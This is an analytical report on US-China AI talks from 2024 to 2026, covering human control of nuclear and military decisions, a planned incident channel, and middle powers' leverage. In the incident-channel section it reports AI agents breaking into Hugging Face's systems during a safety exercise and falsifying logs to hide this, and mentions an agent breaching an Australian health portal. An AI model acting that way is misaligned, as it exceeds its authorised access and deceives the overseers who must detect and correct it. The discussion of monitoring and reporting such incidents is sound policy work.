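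Parity also makes false alarms more likely, because both countries worry about a sudden leap by the other, rather than only the one that is behind. If each worried country has an independent 10% chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one rises from 10% to 19%.

Much therefore depends on whether a small lead could grow suddenly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage while the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn those months into an enormous gap. Near-parity gives both governments time to notice and respond if Wildeford and Delaney are right, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are, either country could leap ahead with little warning and stability could break down within weeks.

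The security of nuclear forces matters at least as much. A government that is sure it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack can tolerate being behind in AI, so threats to submarines and command networks are more dangerous than a better chatbot or coding model. Mazarr writes that, for now, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American officials think they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which adopting AI matters as much as having the best model.

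Near-parity between the United States and China also does not reassure Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading countries' AI projects or stealing their models.

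## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials have held talks about AI since 2024, while both countries prepare to use it against each other. The talks have produced a few statements by the two presidents, a dialogue, and a plan for the countries to warn each other of dangerous incidents. None of these is a treaty or limits what either country may develop.

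### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. Each delegation explained how it saw the risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two governments issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and they held no second round while Biden was in office.

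In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes this as their first agreement on the issue, reached after months of reported resistance. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than some of what followed.

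The statement is a political commitment with no legal force and no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision. If software predicts that enemy missiles will land in 15 minutes and recommends a launch, a president could approve the recommendation with no time to question it and still keep the commitment, even though the software largely determined the decision.

### Beijing, May 2026

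Eighteen months later Trump visited Beijing. The official summaries of the visit do not indicate that the two sides discussed AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) does not mention it. In the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang listed eight areas for more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, and AI was not one of them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Iran, North Korea, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but not AI.

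Officials instead disclosed the agreement to talk in their remarks. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard reported that this confirmed what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said.

The United States and China promised to meet, but two months later they still had no firm date. In July they were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

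### Washington, September 2026

Xi's three-day visit ended on 25 September, and this time both governments mentioned AI in their formal accounts of the visit. China's foreign ministry listed eight points of agreement. According to Mint, these included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). These are again political commitments, and neither government has published rules for the channel.

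The two accounts differ on several points:

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "Artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both presidents agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Talks due in November | The first session | The next round |
| Global rules | Trump rejects "globalist" control | The United Nations should have a central role |

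Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Beijing replied politely but acknowledged only that Americans use the term. Two days later, Guo still called the technology artificial intelligence, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* shows.

The definition of "super intelligence" could matter if the two countries ever write a binding text. The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, so a rule based on its definition would cover the targeting software in today's drones. Researchers use the term more narrowly, and a rule based on their definition would cover nothing that exists yet. A government that wanted to escape the rule would choose the narrower definition. Defining the covered systems by what they can do would avoid the problem.

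In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). It is unclear whether the November session took place. Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe the presidents' conversation but no formal meeting of the dialogue.

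### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The account also includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control (Global Times, 2026). A day after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account.

Bessent then told CNBC about a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

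A ban on any military decision without a human would affect missiles that pick their own target late in flight, and ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule about launching major operations, by contrast, would change almost nothing, since no armed force is known to let software start a campaign. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who approves 500 targets in ten minutes, spending just over a second on each, is involved in choosing them.

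Beijing does not appear to have confirmed either version. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In May, by contrast, a Chinese spokesman confirmed Bessent's account within days of the summit. Xi's remark about human control fits Bessent's description but does not mention armed forces.

The White House has claimed agreements before that China did not confirm. After the May summit, it said the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. Xi may well have agreed to something general that Bessent then made more precise. For now, the agreement rests on an American official's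 report of a private conversation, so it is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These remarks do not identify a particular rule.

Both armed forces still want AI to do more. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he supports the principle Bessent described, but warned that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear. He also said there are few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Without them, the two governments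 will find it hard to specify which decisions a person must make.

### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed. Its main use would be to help one country tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down the computers of a Chinese hospital, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would send a notice after 80% of accidents, and a false one after 20% of attacks, then receiving a notice lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 20%:

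$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8}=20\%$$

But by the same reasoning, silence raises it to 80%. Once a channel exists, a late notice can be worse than having no channel.

Specialists interviewed by VOA described what the two countries would need to build:

1. A duty to report at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents.
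2. A threshold. The governments would have to agree which incidents are serious enough to pass on.
3. Staff. Triolo suggested technical specialists in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. If an incident touched nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said, word should quickly reach both presidents.
4. Protection of secrets. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides handle sensitive information.

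The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the duty to report would be to meet. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026).

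Washington would have had nothing to send for a week after the attack, because the developer did not know about it. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have traced the attack to American servers and taken the silence as a sign of guilt. Legal reporting deadlines would not have helped much, since they usually start when a company discovers the incident. California's 2025 law, for instance, gave developers 15 days from discovery in most cases. A useful reporting duty would also have to make developers monitor their agents closely enough to notice an escape within hours.

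The choice of threshold matters too. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The two thresholds give different answers:

| Incident | Notice under Triolo's threshold? | Notice under Chan's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Yes | Probably not |
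| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | No | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes |

Australia reported the breach of its health portal later in 2026. Neither threshold clearly covers it, although such an event would show Beijing what American agents had become able to do. A lower threshold would cover more near misses like this one but might overwhelm the staff with trivial notices.

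A notice can also reveal secrets, such as an unrepaired software flaw or the fact that a company has a model able to break into well-defended systems. One way to avoid this would be to send a very short notice that states when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether the agent is still running and whom to call. Details of the model and the flaw could come later.

The two governments also have not said how soon after an incident they must send a notice, whether military and intelligence agencies have to report, or whether a notice counts as an admission of blame. Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and a government is unlikely to announce its own deliberate attack. The channel is therefore most useful for accidents and for attacks by criminals or terrorists.

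A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing refused. An office of engineers who exchange routine notices every month might find it easier to keep talking in a crisis than ministers, who refuse calls to show displeasure.

### Notices, parallel safety work and limits

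Warning each other of incidents is the least demanding kind of coordination. The two governments could also work on safety side by side, or they could agree to limit development itself:

| | Incident notices | Parallel safety work | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each government does | Warns the other when something goes wrong | Makes its own AI safer and compares methods | Slows or stops some kinds of development |
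| What it has to reveal | Some facts about failures | Testing methods and rules | Where its chips are and what they do |
| What happens if the other side cheats | It gets no warning of some incidents | It loses little, since its own safety work still helps | It could fall behind |
| Official support | Both governments agreed to a channel | Bessent says both sides expect to exchange testing practices | None from either government |

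Sheehan calls the middle option "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, so each country should reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two countries would still talk, so that each gets better at safety and knows roughly what precautions the other takes. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win.

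Some of this exchange would be sensitive, because a test for whether a model can design a new pathogen may help someone build a model that can. Sheehan would judge each technique by how much it improves safety compared with capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. When sharing techniques is too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing, and researchers outside government could handle less sensitive subjects.

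In several of the models of racing, competitors who learn that they are close to each other take more risks unless an agreement restrains them. American and Chinese officials might therefore do better to share how they test for dangerous abilities than how their newest AI systems scored.

Sheehan's plan does not depend on trust, because he expects officials to learn from conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't believe every assurance. That is plausible, but an expert who understands a danger may have no power to make a company act on it. The plan also does not try to slow AI development. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, better testing in both countries would not be enough. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

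Neither government has proposed limits on AI development. When CNBC asked Bessent how the military agreement fitted with the AI race, he treated the two as separate and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He also claimed that American frontier laboratories are the best defence against AI-based attacks, and that all such attacks come from Chinese models. The second claim is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Some members of Congress, however, want limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

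### Why the talks advanced in 2026

One explanation for the talks is that the race has become closer. Chinese state media and commentators say that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing, according to Asia Times (2026). They point in particular to the AI partnerships that China formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue two months earlier, so the partnerships can't have prompted it.

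The longer record does not fit this explanation well either. The Geneva talks took place when China's lag was at its longest. After DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the lag, more than a year passed before the two presidents agreed to talk about AI. Changes of president and of policy may have mattered more than the gap. A close race may even make talks harder. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this belief complicates any talks. He thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

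The incidents of 2026 seem to explain part of what the United States and China agreed, though the evidence is circumstantial. The May agreement came before the July attack on Hugging Face, and the motive reported at the time was a more general worry about misuse of increasingly powerful systems (South China Morning Post, 2026). The May announcement concerned only a dialogue, but the one in September, after the attack, added a channel for incidents. Bessent also named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for the talks, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

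Trade bargaining best explains why the presidents met so often. Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls and to gain time, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). The same officials handle both trade and AI. Bessent, who manages economic relations with China, worked on the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

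This does not show that China offered cooperation on AI in return for trade concessions. If China did, it gained little on chips, since Washington tightened its controls just before Shenzhen and Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. Sheehan warns against such a bargain because a government that tests its models only to get chips would probably do the work badly. He thinks the United States should walk away if chips are all China wants. Even without an explicit bargain, the dialogue depends on the trade relationship, because a collapse of the tariff truce could end the meetings at which the two presidents discuss AI.

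### The Miami summit

As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors that relies on the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the expected subjects, along with trade and Taiwan.

The two governments will have to divide their attention between AI and the expiring tariff truce. China has also announced export controls on some robots from 29 December. An article reporting the controls also cites a Reuters report that restrictions on certain AI products will follow.

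Before the Shenzhen meeting, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. In Miami, the two governments could go a little further without giving up much by naming the offices that will run the incident channel and publishing a threshold for sending notices. A Chinese statement on military decisions would also show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

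## What other states can change

The G20 summit near Miami will also include governments that build no frontier models but are affected by them. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline ideas there for a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, is a middle power, meaning a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or regulatory influence to affect AI development. American and Chinese developers depend on some middle powers for equipment, memory chips, electricity or customers.

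### Two poles in models, several in supplies

Frontier AI development is still a contest between the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list, counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. In July the European Union (EU) opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from investors. The full €30 billion (about $35 billion) would be about 5% of what the five American companies may spend in 2026.

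*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as having a frontier developer if a company based there has trained a model with more than about $10^{26}$ operations. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below this threshold. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, at roughly $10^{25}$, would fall below it too.

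Control over what AI needs is much more widely spread:

| What they hold | Main states | What they can offer or withhold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking chokepoints | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Chip-printing machines, chip production, fast memory, materials | Much of it relies on American technology, which Washington can control |
| Capital and energy | United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia | Money, power and sites for data centres | They need American chips |
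| Market regulation | EU | Access to about 450 million consumers | American retaliation |
| Talent and users | India | Engineers and a very large user base | Many top researchers work abroad, and most users pay little |
| Military AI | Russia, Israel, Ukraine | Combat data and tested weapons | Small AI industries and foreign chips |

A chokepoint is a step in production that only one or a few suppliers can perform. The clearest example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A Dutch ban on new sales would work slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have. Refusing repairs and spare parts would hurt much sooner. Washington could respond by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines, so each government can cut off supplies the other needs.

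*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that the value of a chokepoint depends partly on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the premium is large, Washington will have the means and the motive to ration its best models, and a country with nothing to trade may lose access. If the premium is small, a country can get by with an open-weight model. Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but warns against threatening to withhold supplies, since that would invite a confrontation. However, a state can get some of the leverage without making a threat, because Washington already knows what it would lose if supplies stopped.

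Military AI is the most widespread, because a drone can find a target with a small model on a cheap chip. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected about 2 million hours of battlefield video, training material that neither the United States nor China has. Russia's industry is weaker, and Ukrainian intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computer in a Russian attack drone. An understanding between the United States and China about human control of weapons would not bind Russia, Israel or Ukraine, which have more recent experience using AI weapons than China does.

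### Sovereign AI in Japan and France

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for programmes that give a country its own models, data centres or chips. Interest rose after June 2026, when Anthropic extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

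Japan's main programme, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It is building models for robots and industry, trained partly on data from Japanese factories that American and Chinese companies can't easily get. But it plans to train them on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each chip does $1.7\times10^{16}$ 8-bit operations a second and Noetra achieves 40% of that, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about a month:

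$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{27{,}500\times1.7\times10^{16}\times0.4}\approx 2.7\times10^{6}\text{ seconds}$$

Noetra would therefore have enough computing power to train a large model, but it might not have the staff or methods to make it a good one. It would still depend on Washington for its next chips, though less than if it rented a model. Chips that Japan had already installed would keep working after a ban, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access at once.

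France has its own AI models but still depends on American companies. Mistral released a model in October that outperforms some advanced Chinese models, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Neither the US nor China can switch off a French model running in a French data centre. But Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

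Both programmes mostly protect against a sudden loss of service, and neither gives its country a supply of advanced chips. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls attempts at independence that stop short of the frontier "sovereignty theatre". In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that a responsible middle power should not give up access to the best foreign models. He is probably right about cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model has a real advantage. But for translation, public services or factory robots, an eight-month-old model that can't be taken away may be worth more than a better one that a foreign supplier could withdraw.

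### The contest for third countries

Under an executive order of July 2025, companies can propose exporting American AI systems as a package of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the US government can help with loans and guarantees. A country that buys the whole package gets very good technology but may find it hard to change supplier later.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that tries to secure the supply of everything AI requires, from minerals to models. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings points out that the draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover an independent project by middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent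 the letter, but by October it had said publicly that trusted partners could not take a substantive part in rival efforts.

China's offer is cheaper and requires less commitment. Its leading models are open-weight, and its state lenders help pay for related projects. AidData, a research laboratory in Virginia, has found official Chinese grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, Business Standard reports. In July Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

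Adoption figures suggest that Chinese open models competed widely with American ones, while Chinese AI services did best where American companies were absent. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. These figures leave out ChatGPT and other closed services, and a download doesn't show that anybody used the model. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 43% in Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable, but very little in North America and Europe. Microsoft sells AI itself, so its estimates need some caution.

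Many governments want both:

- Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and China's new AI organisation three weeks later. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and took in a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025.
- Saudi Arabia's Humain has a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom is also buying Nvidia chips.
- Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, joined the Chinese organisation. An Indonesian economic official said the country should be able to belong to both groups and choose the best system.
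- Japan sides with Washington on security but will probably use cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk work.

The UAE moved closer to the United States. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, it gave up full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American models and investment in data centres. It had enough money and energy supplies to bargain for good terms. A poorer country that aligned itself with one power would have less to bargain with if that power's priorities changed.

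American controls could push undecided countries towards China. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for five third countries because of the risk of diversion, and two of them, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of the Chinese organisation. The requirement will matter little if licences come quickly, but delays will make Chinese chips more attractive than their speed alone would justify.

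### Where other countries have a seat

Most international bodies on AI can study, discuss or recommend, but not compel:

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Publish a yearly summary of evidence on non-military AI |
| UN global dialogue | All UN member states, with companies and researchers | Discuss AI governance each year |
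| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China, but not the United States | Promote cooperation, training and common rules |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States and EU, but not China | Compare testing methods and run joint tests |
| AI summits | Governments and companies, including American and Chinese ones | Agree voluntary statements and promises |

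The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, a limit borrowed from the UN's climate panel. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States against. A scientific panel could still help by giving governments a shared account of the danger, but it can do less for relations between the great powers because it leaves out military AI.

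China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026), and the founders signed the agreement a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will try to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no power to inspect laboratories or punish anyone. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Arab48, *بقيادة صينية*, 2026).

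UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He told the conference the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China gives up little by supporting a central role for the UN, because the UN's AI bodies cannot restrict what China builds.

The safety institutes have less political influence but more technical skill. Their network has been named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since 2025. Its members can run the same test in several languages or laboratories and find out why the results differ. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that such institutes can assess a Chinese open-weight model without China's help. But they need a company's permission to examine an unreleased or closed model thoroughly.

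The AI summits started at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, but China and the United States both endorsed the one in New Delhi. By then the emphasis had shifted from catastrophic risk towards access and economic benefits, which attracted more countries but made the declaration less useful as a basis for restraint.

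### What the EU can enforce

The EU is the main exception to this lack of power. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

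- demand documents and information
- test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so
- order a developer to reduce a risk
- restrict a model, or have the developer withdraw it from the European market
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with an annual turnover of $65 billion, about Anthropic's rate in the summer of 2026, the largest fine would be $1.95 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A company that thought it was about to win the AI race might pay that. Exclusion from the European market would cost it more, $13 billion a year if Europe supplied a fifth of its revenue.

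Scholars disagree about whether these rules change what companies do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that they don't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. European privacy law spread more easily because companies had to rebuild their data systems and saw no reason to keep a second, weaker set. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures in the model itself, and separate versions would be expensive. This seems more convincing for dangerous capabilities, because a company that tests a model for Europe will also know the results when it sells the model elsewhere. It could still release the model in America first, so the EU is better placed to improve testing than to slow the development of frontier models.

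The Act is also weak where the race matters most. R1's training run used less than half the threshold amount of compute, although the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough. Ordering a company to withdraw an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The rules mostly concern what companies put on the market, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

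Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile, according to Schwab and colleagues. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, so a large fine could start a trade dispute. If the Commission never uses its strongest powers, developers will stop treating them as a serious threat.

Few other middle powers could step in. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none required a model developer to run evaluations. Most countries had rules about how people use AI, often written for older technologies. Nearly all of their evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on what they found.

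### Acting together

One proposal is for middle powers to make access to their markets conditional on safety. Suppose a developer has $65 billion in revenue, and meeting a condition would cost it 5% of that, or $3.25 billion. A country that supplies 2% of the revenue can threaten only $1.3 billion, so the developer would rather leave that market than comply. Three such countries acting together can threaten $3.9 billion, which is more than the cost of complying. But the developer's government can break up the group by offering one member better access to chips or threatening another with tariffs. The EU is harder to split because its members share a single market and trade policy, though they still disagree. France, for instance, at first opposed joining Pax Silica.

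Under other plans, states would pool money and computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that "bridge powers" share data and the expensive first stage of training, then pursue research that doesn't require matching American or Chinese scale. Brookings also proposes that governments buy jointly, which would guarantee customers for new suppliers. Its plan concentrates on hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care who controls the software. Brookings expects even this narrower plan to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

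If pooling created another frontier developer, it could add a competitor to the race, which raises the risk in most of the formal models. Finland and Estonia want Europe both to compete at the frontier and to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Independent evaluation is far cheaper and doesn't add a competitor.

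The proposal that has attracted the most governments is to help with standards and verification. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, governments for shared reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross dangerous thresholds. Representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the original text. According to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, leaders from 31 countries took part in a later online meeting, after which experts were to study possible international mechanisms.

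The Netherlands was the only original signatory among the four states with the main chipmaking chokepoints. Britain, which has the best-known safety institute, was also absent, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out. The group therefore had plenty of diplomatic support but few ways to pressure a developer.

In November, France organised a separate appeal in which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and three other companies promised to disclose known risks and plan how to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico, reports that EU ministers called for a global safety agreement on 1 December. But Washington and Beijing had not proposed the limits such an agreement would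 need.

Other states may contribute more through practical help with testing and verification. Britain and Norway agreed in November to explore sharing methods for testing AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. A third country could also host the secure facility where auditors repeat a sample of a data centre's computations. American and Chinese engineers could inspect the facility together before it opened, and neither government would have to send data to the other's territory.

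### More signatories or better monitors

Adding countries to an agreement gives it more ways to fail. If each member has an independent 95% chance of complying for a year, the chance that all comply is 90% with two members, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. Negotiations also take longer, and a small state can hold out for a concession unrelated to AI.

This is a good reason to keep a bargain over frontier limits small, but the calculation treats every breach as equally dangerous. Iceland has no frontier developer, so it would matter little if it broke a rule on frontier training. Only states able to build a dangerous system need to restrain themselves, and at present there are probably two. If better algorithms reduce the computing power required, that number will grow, and an agreement that began with two countries would need a way to admit others.

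MIRI argues that a ban on superintelligence could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access, because they could then deny outsiders the means to build a rival system. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the United States and China in the lead, with an executive council overseeing a technical body that tracks chips and checks their use. Taiwan's chip factories make it essential to such a plan, but Beijing would resist its joining as a separate state. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are nearly as important and would be easier to include.

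In the 1980s Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing. The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network, planned to include more than 300 facilities in 89 countries, detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The network works largely because shock waves from an explosion cross borders. Computation in a data centre leaves no comparable trace abroad, so a third country could monitor it only if the owner let inspectors in.

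A broker also needs both sides' trust, which conflicts with the advice middle powers get about their own interests. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that democracies such as Britain and Japan help the United States beat China and secure access to American technology in return. This may protect their access, but Beijing would have little reason to accept a country that had helped the United States as a neutral inspector.

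Kazakhstan has joined both blocs and signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, but it has little experience of testing frontier models. Britain has that experience but is a close ally of Washington. Singapore may be the best compromise, since it belongs to the network of safety institutes, hosts American AI companies and is considering membership of the Chinese organisation. If Washington insists that its partners stay out of Chinese initiatives, Singapore will have to choose, and the two powers will lose one of the few countries that both might accept.
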